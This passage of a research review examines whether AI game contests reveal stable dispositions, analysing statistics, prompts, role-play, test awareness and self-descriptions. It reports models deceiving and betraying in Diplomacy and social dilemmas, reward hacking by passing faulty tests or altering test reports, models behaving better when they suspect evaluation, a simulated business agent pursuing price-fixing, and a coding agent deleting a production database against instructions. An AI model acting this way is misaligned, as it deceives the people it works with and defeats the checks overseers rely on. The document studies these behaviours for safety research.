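The two p-values do not establish this, though. One lead is statistically significant and the other is not, but the claim is about the change in the lead, which is 3.1 − 0.65 = 2.45 points. Each p-value implies a standard error, about 1.3 points without negotiation and 2.4 with it. If the two sets of games are independent, the standard error of the change is

√(1.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.7

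The change is therefore 0.9 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.4). Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 8 points, so negotiation may have held o3 back a great deal or not at all. The researchers would need about ten times as many games to have a good chance of detecting a true change of 2.45 points. Twenty games with o3 cost $250, so this would be expensive but feasible.

Even if the change were real, it might only show that talking helps Kimi-K2. In one game Kimi-K2 threatened Italy with "a French boot on your throat", got the withdrawal it wanted, and invaded anyway. It could not have bullied anyone without messages, so o3's lead would have grown even if o3 had no scruples.

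A better test would start from a position where o3 can safely take a supply centre from an ally. The researchers could replay it many times, with and without the alliance in the record, and compare how often o3 attacks. They should also order some copies to make the strongest attack available. If those copies find the attack, the others can't have missed it through lack of skill. The researchers' tool for replaying a single turn already makes this test possible.

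### Did the prompt ask for it?

Wording can change a model's play a great deal. Mistral-Small gave fewer hold orders with each of the three increasingly warlike prompts mentioned earlier:

| Prompt | Main additions | Orders to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | | 58.9% |
| First revision | A list of priorities, starting with support for the model's own attacks | 45.8% |
| Second revision | Arguments that holding wastes a turn and that even failed attacks tie down defenders | 40.8% |
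| Third revision | A claim that holding never wins, a demand to name the centres it will capture, and more examples of support orders | 24.1% |

The third prompt also helped Devstral-Small, which won 9 of 10 games as France with it and 3 of 10 with the standard prompt. If the two prompts were equally good, a gap at least this wide would occur only about 2% of the time. An observer would have described the model as timid or aggressive depending on which set of games they saw.

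However, these revisions mix encouragement with teaching. The last one included extra examples of how to write a support order, and the models' moves succeeded more often with each version. Mistral-Small may have attacked more because it was told to, or because it had learned how. To separate these causes, the researchers would have to keep the explanations and examples fixed and change only the tone.

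Duffy and colleagues used simpler prompts for their main benchmark to avoid biasing the models. But they still told the models to expand aggressively, warned them that holds "tend to be wasted orders" and said of the 18 centres needed to win that "nothing else will do". Attacking under these instructions fails the second premise, while declining a good attack easily meets it because the model is acting against the prompt. A game can therefore give weak evidence of aggression but strong evidence of restraint.

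The card game Coup comes closer to a contest without orders because, unlike Werewolf, it never forces anyone to lie. Saba Imran ran 53 games of it for Khoj, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, with six models from 2025: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Each of the six players holds two hidden cards that allow different actions, and a player may claim a card it does not have. If someone challenges a false claim, the liar loses a card. If the claim was true, the challenger loses one. The last player with any cards wins.

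Imran gave the models no extra incentive to win at Coup, yet all six bluffed, and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to do so most readily. They appear to have adopted winning as a goal on their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned that one player was "the biggest threat to me winning the game". This is little evidence of ambition, since anyone playing a card game assumes that the point is to win. The prompt also described Coup as a bluffing game and told the models that they could bluff about their cards. Permission is much weaker than an order, but it still makes bluffing the expected way to play.

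Imran also reports that models made more failed bluffs when they could talk publicly, and interprets this as more honest play. It seems more likely that opponents caught more of their bluffs, since only some models bluffed less often. A stronger experiment would use three prompts: one that permits bluffing, one that forbids it and one that does not mention it. If Sonnet 4 bluffed more than its rivals under all three, the prompt's wording could not fully explain the difference.

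Much smaller changes to a prompt can also affect models' choices. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) put 14 models in realistic versions of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Adding a table of numerical payoffs made them choose the self-interested equilibrium 7.7 percentage points more often and the option best for everyone 10.6 points less often. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that models cooperated more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the instructions used moral language than when they used the language of game theory or risk. Reformatting a persona without changing its meaning also changed the results. The format of the game history shown to the models had much less effect.

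Differences between models can persist when researchers change a game's story but keep its rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), groups of agents decided how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. The researchers then retold the game as a community project. Llama 3.3 70B contributed about 94% of its tokens in both versions. Free-riding by OpenAI's o1-mini fell from 69% to 46% in the retold version, but the model remained much less generous than Llama. The researchers ran that version only once, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

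Contests should therefore use several neutral prompts and report how much each model's score varies between them and whether the models' ranking changes. O1-mini's 69% free-riding rate applies to only one prompt, but the model free-rode more than Llama under a second prompt as well.

### Is the model playing a part?

Even a neutral prompt includes the game's name, which may be enough to suggest a character. Language models are trained on human writing, including war novels, strategy guides and threats between board game players. Imran acknowledges that the models had seen the rules of Coup in training, so they may have been repeating known strategies. Lacort and Alfaro report that DeepSeek's R1 wrote "Your fleet will burn in the Black Sea tonight" in a game of Diplomacy. R1 may be belligerent, or it may only have been imitating how Diplomacy players talk.

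*Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (Moon, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take role-play seriously. The study used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. When given a long life story to continue, these models reproduced people's behaviour in social dilemmas more faithfully. The models could also reflect the year of the original study and the kind of people who took part. A base model's level of cooperativeness depends on whose story it is continuing.

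Developers have trained the models in most contests to keep to one character, the assistant, so giving them another role may change them less. Licato and colleagues tested this in December 2025 in PERIL, their version of Risk. They had GPT-4o mini rate 175,000 short character descriptions on qualities such as strategic thinking and risk-taking, then chose 50 that differed as widely as possible. Four models set priorities for each character in two ways. Under the direct method, the model read the description and gave every possible tactic a weight from 0 to 100. Under the questionnaire method, it answered items in character, such as whether it preferred to spread its influence to less contested regions, and a formula converted the answers into weights.

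The characters then played 1,225 two-player games in each run. With GPT-4o and the questionnaire, the rating for strategic thinking correlated with success at 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in another. In the first run, a geopolitical strategist ranked highest and a child laughing at a street performer ranked lowest. When GPT-4o set the weights directly, the correlations were only 0.08 and 0.05, which fits the earlier point that a persona on its own hardly changes a model's priorities.

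The questionnaire's success is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers decided which tactics each answer would favour. A character that answers like a general gets a general's tactics by design. The direct method is closer to what happens in a contest, but many of the tactics, such as attacking whoever has the most territory, were pointless with two players.

Other experiments found much larger effects. As the section on cooperation described, telling GPT-5.4 Mini to be aggressive almost eliminated its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This is probably because "be aggressive" tells a model how to play, while a biography leaves it to work out how the character would play. Models given different biographies may therefore sound very different but play similarly, so a model's moves are better evidence of its disposition than what it says.

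A more radical objection is that the character exists mainly in the mind of the observer. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a version of this objection to research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper compares that research with attempts in the 1970s to find out whether apes could learn language. It says the ape researchers attributed human traits too freely, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that AI researchers should avoid the same mistakes.

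All three criticisms apply to contests. A model that has learned from human writing will sound like a person with motives, regardless of what produced its words. A long match generates thousands of messages, and spectators quote the most dramatic. Without a prior theory of what a schemer would do, spectators can take almost any move as confirmation that the model is one, interpreting a kept promise as a way to build trust and a broken one as betrayal.

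In Imran's account of Coup, Claude Opus 4 often claimed a card it did not have when another player threatened to steal its coins, even when the odds were poor. Imran attributes this to "heightened fear/risk aversion". But a miscalculation of the odds would produce the same moves, so the games do not show that Opus 4 was afraid.

A model that consistently plays a role has a disposition to act that way, even if, as Lacort and Alfaro argue, there is nothing behind the role except patterns from the training data. Where a pattern came from does not determine whether it will recur. If a model plays the schemer in every negotiation, a company that lets it negotiate with suppliers should expect scheming.

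This reply seems right, but only to the extent that the model plays the part consistently. A model that schemes only when it sees the word "Diplomacy" has a narrow disposition that hardly matters to the company. The objection about role-play therefore becomes a question about which cues prompt the model to play the part, which experiments can answer. Researchers can describe Diplomacy without naming it, change the map to an imaginary continent, or turn the armies into sales teams. They can reduce projection by writing down predictions before the games and hiding the models' names from whoever labels the messages.

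A more direct test separates the character's interests from the model's own score. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model simulates Alpha, an automated trading system that must write a report on a trade. Under one rule, Alpha loses its gains if the report admits to using non-public information. A separate rule gives the model a point for admitting it and takes one away for hiding it. The researchers can reverse either rule, so Alpha's interests align with the model's in half of the combinations and conflict in the other half. A model that hides the information when this helps Alpha but loses the model a point is putting the character's interests ahead of its own score.

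The same test could work in Diplomacy if France gained from a betrayal but the model lost points for it. The test is imperfect because the model's "own" score is also just a sentence in the prompt, so a model that pursues it may be playing another role, that of an obedient participant in an experiment.

### Does the model recognise a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. Each model was asked to classify 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of ordinary use. The main score is the probability that a model judges a randomly chosen test more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

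Models probably recognize that they are being tested more often than they used to. Li and colleagues found that the newest model they tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that recognition also increases steadily with size, across 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. But Li and colleagues asked their models directly, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on what models notice than to a measure of what models think about unprompted.

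Models seldom say that they think they are being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models 1,000 questions from an honesty test. Between 0.17% and 6.1% of the answers showed any sign, even an ambiguous one, that the model thought it was in a test. Yet a simple classifier using the models' internal activity could separate tests from real conversations fairly well. The strength of that internal signal was almost unrelated to what the models wrote. The absence of such remarks from a game log is therefore poor evidence that the models didn't recognize a test.

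Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. The best evidence that it does comes from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about being tested and misbehaved more. So at least part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on suspecting a test. But the same features may also have other effects, such as making a model wary of shady requests, and suppressing them could cause misbehaviour for that reason. Anthropic also withheld some full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often recognised the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

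Other findings suggest a smaller effect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test much more often than earlier models did, with "only modest behavioral effects". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one experiment in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently. So a high recognition score is a reason to check a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is fake.

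In simulated businesses, a model may even behave worse when it recognizes the simulation, because it can excuse misconduct on the grounds that the customers aren't real, as discussed in the section on restraint. Andon Labs reports that Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it anyway. The model also reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. The lab had suspected something similar of Claude Opus 4.6, according to V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6*. So there is no simple correction for test awareness, such as assuming that every model is a little worse than it looks.

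Organisers can make a simulated business harder for models to recognise as a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that models' awareness of being evaluated depends more on whether the task is plausible than on how realistic its surroundings are. For a vending machine business, a sensible workload may therefore matter more than realistic customer emails. The paper also reports that removing instructions that made models reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models.

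Another precaution is to change only the fact that should matter. In an experiment described in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5 read a company's files and reported wrongdoing in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the content about surveillance in one document with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. The model was clearly responding to that document rather than to the general setting. But a document full of obvious wrongdoing is also a strong hint that the scenario is a test, so the researchers had to check separately whether the model suspected one.

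A contest that is plainly a game can't be disguised in this way. The prompts for Diplomacy and Coup begin by telling the model which game it is playing, because it couldn't play without knowing. Since this knowledge is part of the situation, it makes no sense to ask whether the model would have acted differently if it had not known it was in a game. These contests therefore measure how a model is disposed to behave in games.

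A model can recognise that it is playing Diplomacy but still have to guess the purpose of the match, and that guess could distort the result. If it infers that the organisers are ranking strategic skill, it may break promises that it would keep if it inferred that they were studying honesty. Claude Opus 4's loyalty in 2025 could be a disposition, or a response to suspecting that its honesty was being tested. Researchers could replay a position in which betrayal is tempting with three introductions, describing the match as entertainment, a tournament or a test of honesty. If Claude keeps its promises only in the third case, its loyalty is mostly a response to being tested for honesty.

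## How far traits hold across games, opponents and versions

If Claude keeps its promises in Diplomacy, we might call it honest and expect it to keep them elsewhere. Psychologists have long argued over whether the same inference holds for people. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed studies that had looked for one trait in several situations, such as whether children who cheated on a school test also cheated at games. The correlations rarely exceeded about 0.3, so behaviour in one situation predicted behaviour in another poorly. Some psychologists concluded that behaviour depends mostly on the situation. Others replied that traits are real but show up only in averages over many occasions.

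In 1995 Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed that people are often consistent in patterns of the form "if this happens, they do that". For example, one child may hit back when other children tease her but obey when an adult scolds her, while another does the reverse. The two could be equally aggressive on average and still be easy to tell apart. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites later research in which stable differences between people typically account for 20% to 40% of the variation in how they express the Big Five traits from moment to moment.

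If language models have broad traits, the model that breaks the most promises in one game should also break the most in others. If the situation determines behavior, all models should break many promises in some games and few in others. If models have if-then patterns, their ranking should change from game to game, but rerunning the games should reproduce the same changes.

### Splitting a score into parts

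*Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes a person's behaviour as a stable level, plus a response to the situation, plus noise. For several models that each play several games, the equivalent is

score = average + model effect + game effect + model-by-game effect + noise

The average covers all models and games. The model effect is how far one model's average lies above or below it, and the game effect is how far one game's average does. The model-by-game effect is the part of a model's result in a game that the model effect and game effect do not predict. Noise is whatever would change if the same model played the same game again.

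A researcher can claim that one model is more deceptive than another only if the model effects are large compared with the model-by-game effects. Otherwise the order may reverse in the next game. Large game effects move every model by the same amount, so they don't affect this comparison. But they undermine the broader claim that a model "is deceptive", since the same model might take 90% of its chances to deceive in one game and 10% in another. A large model-by-game effect supports only a narrower claim, such as that a model deceives when it is splitting a bill.

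### Broken announcements in six games

In *When Agents Lie* (July 2026), Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick play six games in groups of five copies. Each model played 20 trials of ten rounds in each game. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan of what it meant to do and what it would tell the others. The agents then announced their intentions in turn and finally chose their actions in private. Everyone saw the results before the next round.

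An agent broke its announcement if it did something else, and the break counted as premeditated if the announcement had already differed from the agent's private plan. The promise tracker in Diplomacy could not tell premeditated breaks from other ones. In the diner's dilemma, where the players split a restaurant bill equally, GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements, and nearly all of those breaks were premeditated. In the volunteer's dilemma, where everyone suffers unless somebody gives up a small reward, it broke 29%, but only 4.5% of those breaks were premeditated. In the rest, it had usually changed its plan after hearing the other players.

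The plans are still text that the models wrote on request, and the prompt may have encouraged double-dealing. Its instructions were for the models to maximise their outcome and to state separately what they would do and what they would say. The models also saw their plan again just before they acted.

| Announcements broken (%) | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
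| Diner's dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 | 73.9 |
| Crowded bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 | 61.5 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 | 52.3 |
| Shared lake | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 | 46.0 |
| Public goods | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 | 44.3 |
| Weakest link | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 | 13.4 |
| Average | 48.4 | 33.1 | 64.2 | 48.6 |

GPT-5.2 and Llama range from near-zero to near-total breaking, depending on the game. Shi and colleagues conclude that every model does, but Claude never went above 62%.

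The decomposition shows which entries are surprising. Llama's average is about 16 points above the overall average and the lake's is about 3 points below it, so the two effects predict that Llama would break about 62% of its announcements at the lake. It broke 10%, which makes the model-by-game effect about −52 points. The same two effects account for Claude's perfect record in the weakest-link game, even though it looks more remarkable than Llama's result. Claude's average is 15 points below the overall average and the game's is 35 points below, which predicts a rate of about −2%, effectively zero.

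Squaring the effects and summing them over all 18 entries gives each term's share of the variation. The models account for 16%, the games for 35%, and the model-by-game effects, together with any noise, for the remaining 49%. Noise is probably a small part of that 49%. Even if all 50 decisions in a trial always went the same way, 20 trials would give each rate a standard error of at most 11 points, which could explain only about a seventh of it.

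The 16% figure overstates the support for general traits. Even if models had no general tendencies, their averages would differ somewhat, because each model's six game-specific effects seldom cancel exactly. That alone would produce a share of about 11% here, and by a standard test, chance would produce model effects at least this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). The implied correlation between the models' scores in any two games is about 0.10, even lower than the figure that troubled Mischel. At that correlation, a researcher would need to average scores over about 36 games before the models' general tendencies influenced the averages four times as much as the choice of games did.

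These estimates are very rough because three models are far too few to measure how much models differ. The standard deviation of the three averages is 16 points. If models' averages follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the standard deviation among models in general extends from 8 points to beyond 50, the largest standard deviation possible for percentages. The ranking supports the trait view slightly more than the shares do. Llama had the highest rate in five of the six games, and if the order were random in each game, the chance that one of the three models would do this is only about 5%.

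Even a stable tendency to break announcements may not be a vice. In the diner's dilemma, the Llama agents announced they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one. Each earned 2.99 points a round, while agents in the GPT-5.2 and Claude groups ordered the expensive dish and earned 2.00.

The models also changed during play, which the averages don't show. In the first round, GPT-5.2 broke 64% of its announcements and Claude 66%, averaged over the six games. By the last round, GPT-5.2 was down to about 43% and Claude to 26%. They would have looked about equally dishonest in a one-round contest, and the whole difference between them comes from how they responded to the results. Claude became more honest but not more generous. In the diner's dilemma, it kept ordering the expensive dish but started announcing that it would.

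### Evidence from more models

Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models in six group games. They scored play from 0, the best outcome for the group, to 1, the outcome when everyone plays selfishly. Changing the game moved the score by up to 0.52, while the standard deviation across model families, such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, was 0.08 after adjusting for size. The game mattered more than the family, but a game effect shifts all the models' scores together and so doesn't change their ranking. The published analysis has no model-by-game term, so any differences in how particular models respond to particular games are part of the unexplained variation, which had a standard deviation of 0.22.

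Other experiments found more consistency. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) measured ten models' habits in five games, such as how often they took risks in a game of chicken. Two dimensions, which the researchers interpret as competitiveness and trust in the opponent, captured 69% of the differences between models. That suggests broad traits, although with only ten models, two dimensions would capture a good part of the differences even if the scores were random. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used two versions of the centipede game described earlier. The choice of model affected behaviour more than the version of the game or the type of prompt did. But the two versions differed only in how the players split the pot if nobody took it, so this was an easy test of consistency.

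The share of behaviour attributable to the model therefore depends on how much the games differ and how much freedom they leave players. A study of drivers at red lights would find little difference between cautious and reckless ones, because both stop. A prompt that orders every player to conquer Europe may hide differences between models in the same way.

A model can also look consistent because it does not respond to a good reason to change its behavior. Unlike people, most of the models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* did not cooperate much less when their partners kept changing, so they would look more consistent than people. Hiding the name of the game or telling the model to behave like a human did not necessarily fix this.

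### Copies, strangers and people

A model's behavior can also depend on its opponents. In Shi and colleagues' weakest-link game, Claude Opus 4.6 broke no announcements when it played with its own copies, so a test using only self-play would have given it a perfect score for honesty. When they put one Claude agent in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it broke 60% of its announcements when it spoke first and 13% when it spoke last. Since the lowest effort sets everyone's reward, an agent that speaks first has good reason to cut its effort if the others then promise less. But in more than half of those breaks, the announcement already differed from Claude's plan when Claude made it.

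Another example comes from a hobby project that used So Long Sucker, a game that the mathematician John Nash and three colleagues designed in 1950. Four players put coloured chips on piles, and a player captures a pile by matching the colour of the chip below. A player who runs out of chips must ask the others for more or leave the game. Players need allies to survive, but only one can win. The first version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* (January 2026) reports 146 games between Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B, and 16 in which four copies of Gemini played one another.

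Against the other models, Gemini offered to hold an ally's chips for safekeeping in an "alliance bank", promised to return them later, and then announced that the bank was closed. The phrase "alliance bank" appeared 23 times in those games and never in the games between copies of Gemini. The copies instead talked about taking turns to capture piles, and mentioned "rotation" 377 times, compared with 12 times in the games against other models.

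The change in talk is too large to be chance. The bank's disappearance is probably real too, because 64 Gemini players would have mentioned it about ten times at the earlier rate. This is less certain, since one long swindle can produce several mentions. The project also points out that each copy won about a quarter of the games, but four identical players would do that however badly they treated one another. Each game still had a single winner, so the friendly rotation must have ended at some point.

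According to the project, Gemini cooperates with players it expects to reciprocate and exploits weak ones. A simpler explanation is that copies of a model tend to find one another's proposals sensible, so the first offer to take turns succeeds. A reader of the forum post *So Long Sucker* pointed out that, among better players, a change in deception could reflect either their propensities or the tactics that work at that level. Another reader found that Kimi K2 kept losing track of who had which chips. The author could separate the two explanations of Gemini's behavior by seating it with strong models from other companies. If Gemini stopped running banks, the strength of its opponents would matter. If it carried on, their resemblance to Gemini would matter instead.

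The project later opened the game to the public. The updated version of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that people won 88.4% of 605 completed games against three AI players. Gemini's win rate fell from 70% against AIs to 3.7% against people. The project concludes that AI deception works on other AIs but not on humans.

That comparison is much weaker than it sounds. Gemini's 70% win rate covers only the longest games, in which each player starts with seven chips. *SLS-Bench v1*, the project's own ranking, lists just ten of these, so the 95% Wilson interval runs from 40% to 89%. The January version gave the rate as 90%. Gemini won 40% of the 20 medium-length games and 9% of the 43 short ones. Across all 73 games in the ranking, it won 19, or 26%, close to the 25% an average player would win in a four-player game. Against people, the three AI players together took 11.6% of the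 wins, an average of 3.9% each, so Gemini's 3.7% was about average for the AI players.

The fall in Gemini's win rate is mainly evidence that people were much better at the game. How often Gemini used the "alliance bank" trick is better evidence of a disposition, because a model can try to deceive every opponent but succeed only against weak ones. The trick came up only seven times against people, although Gemini took part in at least 256 of those games. Gemini may have chosen a different approach, or people may have eliminated it before it could open a bank. *SLS-Bench v1* calls its own rankings "not rigorous" because the models faced different opponents. A planned second version will give every model the same three opponents, which will make the models comparable but will measure how each behaves against only that group.

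### Cheating after a teammate's example

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used much better controls to vary the other agents around each agent, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty visible test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told the agent to report a task it could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

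GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" or "rejected". The share of agents that cheated was 94% among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

Vaid found at least two causes for this besides possible imitation of teammates. One is permission. Of the lone agents that read only a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that saw an empty record without that sentence. The other is that a cheat in the record shows agents a working method. Of the lone agents that saw the cheat as an anonymous snippet, 12 of 60 cheated, compared with 4 of 60 without it. A teammate's cheat still had some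 influence when an AI reviewer had rejected it, and 34% of the agents in that experiment cheated.

Seeing an accepted cheat made agents more likely to cheat on the next problem, but most of this effect disappeared when the text of the conversation was removed. Agents that had seen one cheated on a second problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the new record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty.

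The experiments also show a clear model-by-game effect. With no cheats in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated 9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Terra 17%, a difference that could be chance. With one accepted cheat in the record, the rates rose to 86% and 58%. Testing each model alone would not have predicted which was easier to corrupt. Similarly, in the mixed town described earlier, a Claude agent stole only after another agent had burned down its home.

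Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. In all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test, which shows that it had noticed the opportunity to cheat. It kept refusing to cheat under social pressure, though Vaid tested this only on programming problems with one bad test.

### What a model's name refers to

Claude does not always resist bad examples better than GPT does. Two months earlier, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They gave each model ten of a teammate's programs, which a small cheating model had written, and counted how often that model used the same kind of cheat on a new task.

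| Model | Copied a file that alters the test report | Copied code that ends the test early |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two studies do not contradict each other, because they used different cheats and have no Anthropic or OpenAI model in common. Hu and colleagues also warn that a low cheating rate can mean that a model failed to recognise or carry out the cheat. That is unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's low rate, since it is good at programming, but it does apply to many of the small models they tested.

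The three Claude models faced the same tasks and the same teammate, yet their rates for the first cheat ranged from 4% to 85%, almost the full range in the table. Knowing that a model is a Claude therefore hardly helps to predict its behavior in this experiment. The family name is more informative for Gemini, since the two Gemini models behaved almost identically. Even knowing the exact version is not enough by itself to predict behavior, because Claude Opus 4.7's rate fell from 85% to 19% when the cheat changed.

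"Claude" is the name of a series of models from one company, which may share training methods and data but need not share dispositions. 404 Media's headline *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* gave each brand a character, but Affonso found the reverse in newer small models. The Claude that stayed loyal in the 2025 Diplomacy matches was also a different version from the one that lied in the 2026 chart. Claims about a whole family can still be tested. Kumar and colleagues found differences between families even after adjusting for size, and Affonso's large Claude models had very similar cooperation rates. But the evidence has to cover several versions and show that they differ less from one another than from other companies' models.

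Copies of one version can also behave differently if they have different experiences. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a swarm of agents with identical weights came across a way to fool an automatic grader. Some used it, about 24% warned the others or complained, and others never noticed. An agent's situation includes everything it has read so far, so two agents in the same contest may be in different situations.

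A single contest can therefore support, at most, an if-then profile of one model version, which states roughly how likely that version is to act in a certain way against particular opponents under particular instructions. GPT-5.2's tendency to escalate when a nuclear crisis had a deadline is a candidate for such a profile. To count as a pattern and not just a list of things that happened, the tendency has to recur when the story, map and wording change but the deadline stays.

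Several contests together can support more than that. Claude Opus 4.6 started by breaking announcements in five of Shi and colleagues' six games. By the last round, the rate at which it broke them had fallen by at least a quarter in four of those games and had hardly changed in the fifth, the volunteer's dilemma. "Announces more truthfully once it has seen the results" is still an if-then statement, but it covers games about fishing, bills and public funds. If it also held in new games with new opponents, it would be close to what people usually mean by a trait. The evidence would still cover only Opus 4.6, so researchers would have to run the games again for its successor.

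## Whether play predicts self-description or conduct outside the game

A model might show the same tendency in every game but not outside them. Psychologists have two standard checks for a measure of a trait. They ask whether it agrees with other measures of the same trait, as a new anxiety test should rank people in much the same order as older tests. They also ask whether it predicts behaviour that matters, such as whether job applicants who score high on conscientiousness turn up on time. A contest score for honesty would pass both checks if the models that keep their promises in Diplomacy also did well on other tests of honesty and were more truthful with the people they work for.

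A disagreement between two measures doesn't show which one is wrong. If a model describes itself as loyal on a questionnaire but betrays everyone in Diplomacy, the questionnaire, the game or both may be measuring loyalty poorly.

### How models describe themselves

In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 464 pairs of opposites, such as kind and cruel. Members of the public had already rated 2,000 fictional characters on the same pairs, so the researchers could find which characters each model resembled. GPT-5's closest matches included Data, the android in Star Trek. Qwen2.5-32B, which rated itself towards "genocidal" and "traitorous", was similar to Theon Greyjoy from Game of Thrones.

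The study's main correlations show how well each self-portrait hangs together. In the fictional characters, some traits tend to occur together, such as being reserved and being introverted. The researchers used these patterns to predict each of a model's ratings from the other 463, then correlated the predictions with the actual ratings. The correlations were between 0.76 and 0.87 for the 12 models they class as closed, and between −0.03 and 0.49 for the ten they class as open. (The closed group includes DeepSeek-V3, which the study lists elsewhere as open, so openness alone can't explain the gap.)

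These correlations measure the consistency of a model's self-description, not its accuracy. A model that called itself honest, kind and loyal would get a high correlation even if it lied frequently. A low correlation means only that the model's self-ratings conflict, as with Llama 4, which rated itself as both respectful and traitorous.

Prama and colleagues then compared the self-ratings with documented failures, and concluded that models' behaviour doesn't reliably show the virtues in their self-descriptions. The failures include court filings that cited cases invented by chatbots. In another failure, from April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude deleted a company's production database in nine seconds, despite an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user asked for them.

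Such cases show that a model that rates itself as careful isn't always careful. They don't show whether self-ratings predict anything, because the researchers didn't count how often each model fails. Some of the failures also involved products that weren't among the 22, such as Google's Bard. Grok 4 rated itself as more rebellious than Gemini 2.5 Pro rated itself, so one test would be to give both the same orders and see which disobeys more often.

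Self-descriptions may also vary too little between models to predict much. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* reports that seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. Marginal Revolution's *What do the AIs think of us?* (2026) quotes a study in which all 31 models ranked power last among their values. An answer that every model gives can't explain why only some escalate in a war game.

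Changing the language barely affects some of these answers. According to Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages*, ChatGPT-4o scored 4.74 out of 5 for open-mindedness in English and 4.81 in Mandarin. In the game experiments described earlier, however, switching from English to Vietnamese changed the order of the models.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

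A questionnaire can give consistent results that have little to do with how a model behaves. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a test framework for 18 models and reports that researchers can both measure a chatbot's personality reliably and shape it precisely. But Serapio-García, who worked on the framework, warns in Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* that a chatbot can call itself very agreeable and still "behave aggressively when carrying out real-world tasks".

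*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested the connection directly by giving 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-regulation, then tasks adapted from psychology. In the risk-taking task, the model chooses how many of 32 cards to turn over, after being told that some earn points and others lose them. Another task measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing view.

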